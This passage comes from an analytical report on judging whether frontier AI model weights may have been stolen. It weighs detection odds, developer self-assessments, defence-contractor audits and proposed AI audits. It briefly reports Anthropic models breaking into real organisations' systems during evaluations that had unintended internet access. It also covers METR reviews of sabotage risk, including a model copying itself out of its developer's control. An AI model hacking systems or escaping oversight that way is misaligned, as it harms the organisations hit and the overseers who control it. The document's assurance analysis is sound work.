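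The month, the model and the route through a vendor match in the two accounts, but the methods match only in part. In Anthropic's August account, contractors at data-labelling companies used a software flaw to get a key. In the press account, a forum group used one member's credentials and information from another company's breach. These could be incomplete descriptions of one event, but neither The Next Web nor the security blog connects them, and the public evidence doesn't show whether they are. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether there were one or two events, because two separate failures would be stronger evidence of poor detection than one.

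Anthropic says the contractors took no weights, so the incident is mainly evidence about how well misuse is detected when access runs through outside companies. Fortune (2026) quotes a security expert who thought unauthorised access was "bound to happen" as Anthropic gave more users access. Each new vendor also adds a place where someone outside Anthropic has to notice misuse.

Anthropic provides a clearer case. From May 2025 to April 2026, it had no biological filters on contractor traffic because a setting meant for internal use applied to all traffic from the human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people rated or talked to its models. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so there would have been no warnings whatever anyone typed. In the formula, d was zero for that channel, and eleven months without warnings provided no evidence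 of safety.

The setting affected conversations, not access to the weight files, and neither account of it mentions any loss of weights. It still matters for weight security because it shows that one mistake can disable both a safeguard and the record that would reveal its absence. Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A developer can't estimate d correctly for a system it hasn't considered. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed, so an assessor should lower d somewhat for systems that Anthropic hasn't yet re-examined.

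### Silence outside the company

An assessor without access to the developer's staff or logs may have to rely on the absence of any public report. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employee discussions. OpenAI's executives told staff that April but didn't inform the FBI or announce the intrusion publicly. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so this wasn't a theft of weights.

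The public therefore heard nothing for more than a year about an intrusion that the company knew about. For an outside assessor, d is the chance that the developer notices a theft multiplied by the chance that it then tells anyone. If the chance of noticing is 60% and the chance of telling is 50%, d is only 30%, and a starting estimate of 20% falls only to 14.9% when no theft is reported. A legal duty to report thefts would raise the chance of telling, but such a duty can leave out thefts that injure nobody, as California's does.

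The case also shows why the assessor should ask about more than the weights. In 2023, OpenAI could have truthfully said it had no evidence that anyone had taken its weights, while knowing that an intruder had read technical discussions. Because those discussions might help somebody plan a later theft, an assessor who knew about the intrusion might raise p before considering that no theft was detected afterwards.

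### When silence counts

The absence of a detected breach is strong evidence against a theft that would be hard to miss. If someone had posted a leading model's weights online, as happened with LLaMA, users would probably have found and shared them within days. If the initial estimate of the chance of such a leak was 5% and the chance of detecting it, d, is 99%, then after a few months without a detection the probability falls to about 0.05%, and the assessor can disregard this possibility. The absence of a detected breach is also fairly good evidence against theft by criminals who make their money from extortion.

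The absence of a detected breach is evidence against theft by a stealthier attacker when the developer can show that its records cover every copy of the weights for the whole period, that the attacker couldn't have altered those records, that the developer measured outbound network traffic, that the companies hosting the weights had to report intrusions, and that enough time has passed for even a slow investigation to discover a theft.

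The developer's wording often shows whether anybody searched for a theft. "Nothing came to our attention" means that no alarm went off and nobody complained. Accountants use almost the same phrase after a review, which is less thorough than a full audit. "We looked and found nothing" describes a search, which can uncover thefts that the alarms missed. Suppose the alarms have a 30% chance of revealing a theft, and a search would find 70% of the thefts they miss. Adding the search raises d from 30% to 79%. The probability of theft, again starting from 20%, then falls to 5.0%, compared with 14.9% for the alarms alone. The improvement is much smaller if the search uses the same incomplete logs as the alarms.

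A developer that has searched should be able to say where it looked, over what period, for what signs, and how often the method would miss a real theft. Anthropic could say most of this about the eleven months without filters. It still had the raw conversations, so it used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

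This is much better evidence than an empty list of warnings, but a clean random sample of 30 can't rule out problems in nearly one in ten of the roughly 380 test transcripts. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations, and The Next Web doesn't report how many the model would have missed.

A search can also show that an earlier lack of detected incidents was very weak evidence that none had occurred. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems on three occasions during security evaluations that unintentionally had internet access. thezvi notes that Anthropic found the incidents only in a large review of past runs, which it began because of events at OpenAI. Before that review, Anthropic could have said that it knew of no such incidents.

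The review covered 141,006 runs, but the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation those runs included, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. An assessor should ask the same kind of questions about a search for stolen weights, because the number of records examined doesn't show what share of the relevant records was covered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. If the new monitoring works, a month with no detected incidents in that part of the company is stronger evidence that none occurred than it was before the review.

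## How far a developer's own security assessment can be trusted

When a developer says it searched its logs and found no theft, an outside assessor usually has only the developer's word for it. Most published claims about weight security are likewise *self-assessments*, a developer's judgements of its own security, and they can be wrong even when the people who write them are sincere.

How much a favourable self-assessment should count depends on how often developers with weak security would publish one too. As an invented example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer can withstand criminal groups. Suppose also that 95% of developers that can withstand them would publish a favourable self-assessment. If 60% of those that can't would also publish one, reading it should raise the assessor's estimate to 61%. If only 10% would, it should raise the estimate to 90%.

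The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the self-assessment has a 95% probability when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6. If the second probability is 10%, the ratio is 9.5. With a ratio of 1, the self-assessment would not be evidence either way.

### How an honest assessment can mislead

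A security team can assess only the systems it has listed, and it tends to know the best-protected ones best. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights in five places and assesses four of them thoroughly. Most of the risk may still lie in the fifth, because a thief will look for the easiest copy to take. A developer can leave out a system by accident, as Anthropic did with its human-feedback platforms, which it hadn't thought of as a source of risk. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every place that holds the weights and check it against something other than the assessment, such as cloud bills or records of file transfers.

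A security control can also exist without working. A developer may give all staff hardware login keys but still have an old server that accepts passwords, and an intruder needs only one such server. Someone filling in a checklist will tick the box for hardware keys whether or not every system requires them. A tester has to try logging in without a key to find out.

A single weakness can make several controls fail together. Suppose a thief has to defeat three controls, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one case in a thousand. But if one administrator account can switch off all three, the chance that they all fail is at least the chance that the thief obtains that account's login. DigiNotar's certificate servers had this weakness, and a team that reviews controls one at a time can easily miss it.

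Developers know much less about their partners' systems than about their own. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company can read the contract and the company's security certifications, but it may not be able to inspect the building or see who logged in to the machines. The developer's self-assessment then includes the cloud company's self-assessment, and the developer often doesn't disclose this.

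Undefined terms cause a different kind of error. Everyone at a developer may agree that the weights are "highly protected" against "insiders" but disagree about who the insiders are, and an outside reader may be thinking of yet another group. A useful check is to ask readers how many people the term covers. If two readers give very different numbers, they are assessing different claims.

Finally, the people who make the judgement usually have a stake in the result. They may have designed the controls, own shares in the company or want to release a model on time. This can bias even an honest assessment, because security evidence is often ambiguous and they can resolve each doubt in the company's favour. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic to declare safeguards on track suggests that conscientious staff feel such pressure too. But a developer's engineers know of weaknesses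 that no outsider would think to look for, and most of them have good reasons to want the weights safe.

### When the developer knows better

A developer may also publish a claim it knows is false. Outsiders will find this hard to tell from an honest mistake, since the developer holds the records that would show the difference. The assessor doesn't need to know which it was to decide whether to treat the weights as exposed, because the weights lack the claimed protection either way.

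Whether a developer's false claim was a lie or an honest mistake affects how far an assessor should trust its other claims. A developer that honestly misjudged its login system may still have described its network limits accurately. But if it lied about the login system, the assessor should stop relying on any of its statements that nobody else has checked.

The threat of punishment discourages developers from lying, but only in statements specific enough to be false. A company's claim that it takes security seriously is too vague to prosecute.

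### What auditors found at defence contractors

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI developers' security claims with independent tests of the same systems. The best measurements of a similar problem concern American defence contractors. Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a government standard. For years, the Defense Department mostly took their word that they did.

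The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which the Secretary of Defense requested in 2018, checked the security controls of nine contractors. The auditors first picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 because the contract had expired or the company didn't keep controlled unclassified information on its own systems. They added one company from an earlier audit to the remaining nine. One of these ten used government equipment, so the auditors looked only at a security incident there.

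| Weakness | Contractors (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Inadequate locking of idle sessions or limits on failed logins | 8 |
| Login without a second factor, such as a token | 7 |
| Weak passwords | 7 |
| Slow repair of known vulnerabilities | 6 |
| Unprotected data on removable media | 6 |
| No activity reports, and no review for unusual activity | 3 |
| Access beyond what a user's job required | 3 |
| No identification of vulnerabilities | 2 |
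| Missing physical security, such as cameras or visitor logs | 2 |
| No oversight of an outside company that protected the network | 1 |
| No record of security incidents | 1 |

The figure in the second row may be too low. The auditors counted seven contractors in their summary, but elsewhere they name nine that lacked a second authentication factor on some or all of their workstations.

All nine contractors had signed contracts that required these protections, but some believed they could do without them. An administrator at one said that a second login factor was a financial hardship for small businesses and that he believed it was not standard among them. An official at another thought it unnecessary because the company's building was well protected, but physical security does not stop attacks over the internet. A third contractor switched on the missing protection during the audit.

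Three of the nine contractors also weren't reviewing their networks for malicious activity, so they could have truthfully said they had detected no breach even if one had occurred. Even when contractors knew of an incident, they couldn't always determine whether it involved private information. This was true of 84, about a third, of the 248 incidents that 126 contractors reported to the Defense Department between March 2015 and June 2018.

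The department couldn't correct the contractors because its contracting offices had no process for verifying their security and didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information. Neither the tenth company nor the responsible agency acted promptly after classified information spilled onto a commercial cloud and a webmail server, where it stayed unprotected for almost two years.

The auditors didn't draw a random sample, so nobody can calculate from these nine how many of the 12,075 contractors had the same weaknesses. Frontier AI developers also have far more money for security than a small machine shop, and Anthropic's published controls would cover several rows of the table if they work as described. But the audit is good evidence that companies can agree to security requirements in writing and then fail to meet them, and that their customer may not notice until someone inspects.

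### Scores that contractors give themselves

In September 2020, the Defense Department issued an interim rule requiring its contracting officers to verify whether contractors had implemented the standard. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) noted that the rule covered only contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020, so older contracts could continue without a check.

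Contractors now score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. It loses up to five points for each one it misses, so scores can fall far below zero. The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* describes three levels of assessment, which differ in depth and in how much confidence the result deserves. A contractor's own assessment is the lowest level, called "Basic", and earns only low confidence under the contracting rules because the contractor produced the score.

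Public data comparing these scores with outside audits is poor. HCRS, a firm that sells help with compliance, claimed in a press release that audits had found errors at 75% of contractors that said they met every requirement. It attributed the figure to another company, FutureFeed, and gave no sample size. If the auditors went first to contractors they suspected, the true share would be lower. They might also have counted one missed requirement out of 110 as an error. The figure is a reason to doubt claims of full compliance, but it is too unreliable to use as an error rate.

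*US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors. Their average self-assessed score had risen from +33 to +51 in a year, but the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate had fallen from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Only 1% felt completely prepared for outside certification.

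Contractors may have been inflating their scores, or they may have become more realistic as outside assessments approached and they learned more about the requirements. We can't tell which from the survey, because it measured confidence rather than accuracy. CyberSheath, which published the survey, also sells security services to contractors. Still, if a third of the people responsible for the scores aren't strongly confident in them, outsiders shouldn't assume the scores are accurate.

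Some false scores have led to legal action. The False Claims Act lets the US government sue companies that knowingly make false claims to obtain federal money. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that kept a positive score on file with the government while its own records showed a score of −142. The contractor did not correct the score until three months after it received a subpoena from the Justice Department, and it later settled for $4.6 million. This was one of seven cybersecurity settlements the department announced in 2025.

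The seven settlements include only cases that the government found and pursued, so they don't show how common such claims are. But they show that a large penalty may not be enough to deter lying. Suppose a false score brings a contractor $1 million in profit and costs it $4.6 million if the government finds out. Lying is then profitable, on average, whenever the chance of discovery is below about 22%.

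### The stalled move to outside certification

The Defense Department planned to replace much of this trust with outside checks under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the first version, in 2020, was to require third-party assessments across the defence industry, but that in November 2021 the department cut the programme's five levels to three and let many more contractors do their own annual assessments. Rule-making then took until late 2025.

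Phase I of the Pentagon's CMMC requirements for defense contractors began in November 2025 and relies on self-assessments. Phase II would have required independent assessors to certify many contractors from 10 November 2026. About 80,000 companies were likely to need this certification, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). On 13 July 2026, the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) suspended Phase II. It kept the self-assessments and the underlying duty to protect data, and said it would also carry out some assessments itself (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, Department of War, 2026).

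Officials gave cost as the main reason for pausing the cyber audit rule. Suppliers had complained of bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there weren't enough assessors to finish the audits in time.

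By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). CMMC's Phase II was still on hold on 18 November, when small contractors testified in Congress. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who had received an estimate of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. He wanted the government to keep the standard but mark more clearly which information needed protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay.

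Cyber AB, which supports third-party certification and has an interest in its return, told the department that contractors' self-assessments had already failed. *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, warns that the suspension does not reduce liability for inaccurate scores and may increase it, because self-assessment is now the main check.

The department opposes certification because it is expensive and slow, not because evidence shows that self-assessments are accurate. Those objections are much weaker for frontier AI. A $200,000 assessment would be ruinous for a five-person company, but it is about 0.25% of the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost. There are also perhaps a dozen frontier developers to inspect, compared with 80,000 contractors. However, a serious test of weight security would cost more than a CMMC assessment, and few people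 have the skills to imitate a state attacker.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

A public argument about Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment shows how little an outsider may be able to settle from a developer's own statements. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months earlier. It ran as follows:

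1. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from data centres in many regions, so copies of the weights must be in those data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could get a team to the machines, for example by having someone alter an access log or reroute traffic.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running machine could extract the weights.
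5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its commitment.

Outsiders can check the first step in the policy and largely confirm the second from the hosts' published lists of regions. The third and fourth are inferences. For the fourth, Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic described how to protect models while they run. He thought most data centres didn't yet have those protections, but he hadn't inspected any.

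Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to all deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked him to confirm that no host could extract the weights even with support from its top executives. According to Habryka, Clinton answered in a brief email that the May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern, and he added some comments off the record.

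Clinton's two answers are compatible, because Anthropic may apply the same controls everywhere without requiring them to stop a host's own staff. But a reader who saw only the public reply could easily have concluded that the controls would stop those staff.

Holden Karnofsky said explicitly that the policy did not cover theft of model weights by the cloud companies hosting them. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve it. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access as insiders, whoever employed them, because they are all hard to defend against in similar ways, and he cited a CISA definition in support. His main concern with models of that capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he didn't think theft by a cloud company added much to that risk.

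Habryka replied that "insiders" normally meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He had asked somewhere between 5 and 15 people, who agreed with him. Several chatbots also agreed, but their answers are weak evidence because they depend on how he phrased the question. Readers he consulted had expected the exclusion to cover about 50 to 100 people, while he estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber them.

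Karnofsky and Habryka then found that they had been interpreting "sophisticated insider" differently. The policy defined the term by access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and after asking around he still wasn't sure why the policy used the other wording. Habryka pointed out that his argument applied again under this narrower meaning, because a data-centre manager without authorised access wouldn't be a sophisticated insider and Anthropic would have to protect the weights against that person. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights but said he wasn't confident.

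An outside assessor has no demonstrated defence under either reading. Under the broad reading, Anthropic made no promise about a large group of people at other companies. Under the narrow one, Anthropic did make a promise, and the public evidence that it kept that promise consists of Clinton's general statement and Karnofsky's guess.

Habryka put the chance that a neutral judge would accept his reading of the policy at 75%. He thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of the theft, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all. In a postscript, he suggested that Microsoft's weaker security might let in many other attackers, but said he was really not confident of this.

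His 6% is roughly an upper limit on the yearly chance of such a theft, since an attempt might fail. An assessor who accepted that figure would treat the weights as protected from the hosts under the 10% threshold from the earlier illustration, but as exposed under the 1% threshold for a much more dangerous model. So Anthropic may have been right that the risk was small for its models at the time, but Habryka was right that readers couldn't tell what it had promised.

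An independent inspector could have confidentially answered most of the open questions within a few days: whether the hosts encrypt the weights while a model runs, which of the hosts' staff can log in to the machines, and whether Anthropic sees the access logs. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. An assessor should ask whether Anthropic's February 2026 definition of a sophisticated insider includes the hosts' staff.

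### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has let outsiders examine other parts of its self-assessments, with mixed results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 itself takes actions that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report and an internal review by its own stress-testing team, and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed that the risk was low.

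The process also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew which passages were incomplete. Readers had no such markings for the six redacted caveats about weight security in August 2026.

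In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In May, a harsher third review by METR (2026) examined the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative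 one and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer can thus reach a correct conclusion from inadequate evidence, and a reader who checks only whether the conclusion was correct won't notice that the evidence was inadequate.

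None of the three reviews tested whether an outsider could steal the weights. The 2025 review did consider whether Opus 4 might copy itself out of Anthropic's control, and METR agreed that this added little risk. But that judgement concerns the model's abilities and behaviour, not what a hacker could reach.

METR's fallback would also be much less useful for weight security. Researchers can test a public model themselves, and if it had automated a whole field of research, many people would probably have noticed. They can't test the defences around its weights in the same way, or count on hearing about a theft. An assessor who finds the developer's security evidence inadequate may therefore have nothing else to rely on.

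### What a self-assessment is good for

A developer's statements about its own security are most believable when they count against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of developers that can't withstand a top state attacker would admit it, and that 2% of those that can would say they can't out of excessive caution. An assessor who initially put the chance that a developer can withstand such an attacker at 50% should lower it to about 5% after the developer says it can't. Anthropic has said that it hasn't made the investments needed to stop capable states, and an assessor can act on that admission without waiting for an outside test.

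Some admissions also serve the company that makes them. Anthropic says it could not stop these attackers, but adds that no other frontier developer could either, which makes its own weakness look normal. It also knows less about its competitors' systems than about its own. The assessor should therefore give full weight to Anthropic's admission about itself and less to its claim about other developers.

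A self-assessment can give outside testers specific claims to test. "We limit how fast data can leave" is hard to evaluate because it doesn't state the limit. If a developer wrote that no account can send more than 50 gigabytes a day out of the network, a reader could work out that stealing two terabytes through one account would take 40 days, and ask whether anyone reviews the traffic at least once in that time. A tester could try to exceed the limit or use several accounts at once.

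Precise claims also let others hold a developer to account later. The contractor with the score of −142 had filed a number that investigators could compare with the one in its own records. A developer could similarly state that on a given date it held copies of a model in four named places, and that every request to read them needed a second person's approval. If an investigation later found a fifth copy, or a request that one person had approved alone, there would be no need to argue about what the developer had meant.

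## What outside evidence could lift the presumption

Outsiders can check a developer's security claims by reading its documents, questioning its staff, attacking its network or verifying which software its chips are running. Passing one of these checks can be much stronger evidence of security than passing another, so an assessor has to judge the check as well as the result.

### What a pass is worth

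Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model's weights are secure against theft by criminal groups. The developer then passes either an attack exercise, in which an independent team tries and fails to reach the weights, or a paper audit, in which someone reads the developer's security policies and issues a certificate. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a developer with secure weights would pass either test 95% of the time, while one with stealable weights would pass the attack exercise 40% of the time and the paper audit 80% of the time.

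Among 1,000 developers in this position, 400 have secure weights and 600 have stealable ones. If all of them go through the attack exercise, 380 of the secure group and 240 of the others pass. A pass therefore raises the assessor's estimate that a developer's weights are secure from 40% to 61% (380 of 620). The certificate goes to 380 of the secure group and 480 of the others, so it raises the estimate only to 44% (380 of 860).

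The likelihood ratio is 95/40, or about 2.4, for the attack exercise and 95/80, or about 1.2, for the certificate. Secure weights pass both tests equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often stealable weights pass.

A failure can be more informative than a pass. Of the developers that fail the attack exercise, 20 are secure and 360 are not, so a failure cuts the estimated chance that a developer is secure from 40% to about 5%.

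These figures concern whether criminals could steal the weights, while the presumption concerns whether anyone has. Suppose that, if criminals could steal the weights, there is a 30% chance they already have. The chance of exposure to them is then 60% × 30%, or 18%, before any test. It falls to 17% after the certificate and 12% after the attack exercise, both above the illustrative 10% threshold. If a second team attacks independently and also fails, the chance that the weights are secure rises to 79%, and the chance of exposure falls to about 6%. This assumes that the defences stayed the same throughout the period. If the developer repaired its network after March, a pass in October doesn't rule out a theft in March.

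Nobody seems to have measured how often insecure AI developers pass such tests. *AI Security Priorities* calls for studies of whether security assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations with good scores suffer fewer incidents. Until those studies exist, an assessor has to estimate the likelihood ratio from what the testers could have found.

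### When two passes count as one

The second attack exercise counted in full because the second team might have found a route that the first one missed. But two auditors who read the same documents will both be misled if a policy describes a control that doesn't work. Once the first has issued a certificate, the second will almost certainly do so too, whether or not the weights are secure. The likelihood ratio for the second certificate is therefore close to 1, and the estimate stays at 44%.

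An assessor who overlooks this can become far too confident. Counting five such certificates as independent would raise the estimate from 40% to 61%, as much as a successful attack exercise would, although nobody had tested anything after the first audit. A second audit counts as separate evidence only to the extent that it could have found something new. For example, one auditor might read the rule that two employees must approve each request for the weights, while another checks who approved a sample of real requests.

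A developer can also weaken good evidence by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it commissions three independent attack exercises and publishes only a passing result. If a developer with stealable weights has a 40% chance of passing each exercise, it has a 78% chance of passing at least one. A published pass then raises the estimate only from 40% to 46%, hardly more than the certificate does. The developer can avoid this by announcing every exercise before it starts and committing to report the outcome.

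The likelihood ratio also gives a rough ranking of outside evidence. The table lists the strongest evidence first, assuming that the developer passes each test and that each test is as good as those available now or soon.

| Evidence | What it bears on | How a pass can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a government agency that knows state methods | Whether weights are stealable | The agency withheld its best tools, or a rival has different ones |
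| Attack by an independent team | Whether weights are stealable | The real attacker has more time, money or freedom |
| Audit with access to non-public evidence | Both whether weights are stealable and whether someone stole them | The auditors' sample left out the weak spot |
| Hardware-backed proof | Whether weights are stealable | A copy exists where the hardware doesn't protect it |
| Intelligence that finds no copy | Whether someone stole the weights | The rival hid its copy well |
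| Standard security certificate | Whether weights are stealable | The certificate didn't cover the weights |

### Standard certificates

SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are the evidence of security that business customers most often request. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with criteria published by the American Institute of CPAs. The more demanding version also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and reviews whether those controls work.

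In both cases the auditors see internal documents, interview staff and examine samples of records. A pass is some evidence that the company does routine things properly, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. This matters for weights because many intruders get in through routine mistakes. But the company largely decides which systems the audit covers, and the auditors don't have to try to steal anything. A developer could get a certificate for the service its customers use while leaving out its research cluster, which holds copies of the same weights.

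An assessor should therefore ask for the full report, not just the certificate. The report describes which systems the auditors examined, and a SOC 2 report also lists the controls that failed the auditors' tests. If the report doesn't mention the systems that store the weights, it is almost no evidence about whether the weights are secure (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

A security certificate can give false comfort. PwC had certified DigiNotar before an intruder took over the company's systems, though under a different standard from SOC 2 or ISO 27001, so the case doesn't show how often those audits are wrong. Auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had a strong reason to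 keep its client happy, and it was partly checking work it had helped to design. A security auditor that also sells advice to a developer may have the same problems.

### Audits with access to non-public evidence

Brundage and colleagues propose more thorough audits of AI companies, in which independent experts would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, harmful effects on users such as emotional dependence, and information security failures, including theft of weights.

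The proposal has 48 named authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. Their argument for more auditing therefore deserves a close look, though they are also frank about what an audit can miss.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can give a false picture of the rest. An auditor who tests only the public service, for example, could accurately report that it is secure even though a thief could take the weights from poorly protected storage.

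The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion, so they aren't comparable to RAND's security levels, which describe the attacker a system can withstand. For example, an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is very poor.

| Level | Access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks or months of queries to versions of one AI system, a few internal documents, written statements from the company and interviews with key staff | Possible already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
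| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months, with partial access to the workings of key models, samples of logs, security documents, records of past incidents and interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
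| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and laboratory tests of sample chips | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit is almost no use for judging weight security. Its auditors mostly query a model, which doesn't show who can copy the weight files, and they largely accept the company's statements. They can't detect a gap between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do.

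AAL-2 is the first level that could shift an assessor's estimate much. Its auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and can detect basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In the hypothetical case with two months of patchy logs, an auditor who sampled only the other four months would find nothing wrong.

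At AAL-3, auditors would directly verify every important part of the company's information security and could detect most concealment. But someone could compromise the monitoring itself, and the paper acknowledges that a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a powerful organisation, to the standard rival countries would need for a treaty.

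Despite the dates in their table, the authors describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. One obstacle is proving that nothing important is missing. Their example is someone who carries weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which leaves auditors little to find. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

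An audit with access to logs and incident records can also help establish whether a theft occurred. Interviews are useful because staff may know of an intrusion that the company never announced, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claims, and note that both have strong precedents. However, these methods can reveal a theft only if someone inside the company noticed it.

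### Who pays the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its auditors can favour lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the companies they audit, and require other team members to disclose any they hold. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting.

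Payment couldn't depend on the result, but an auditor might still soften its findings to win the next contract. In other professions, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. Frontier AI has so few companies that specialist auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than the developer. The paper mentions insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best.

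They also propose an oversight body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the board the United States created after Enron's collapse to supervise auditors of listed companies. Such a body could repeat some audits with a different team and the same access, which would help show how often auditors miss a weakness.

Until these safeguards exist, an assessor should ask who chose the auditor, what share of its income comes from the developer, whether it can publish without the developer's permission, and whether it could lose future access after an unfavourable report. If the answers show that the auditor depends on the developer, stealable weights are more likely to pass the audit, so a pass is weaker evidence that the weights are secure.

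### Attack exercises

In an attack exercise, often called red-teaming, hired specialists try what a thief might try, such as tricking employees into revealing passwords, looking for flaws in software or combining several small weaknesses. The exercise can reveal failures that no document mentions. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a team breaks in easily, an attacker with similar skills probably could too, but a real attacker may succeed where the team failed.

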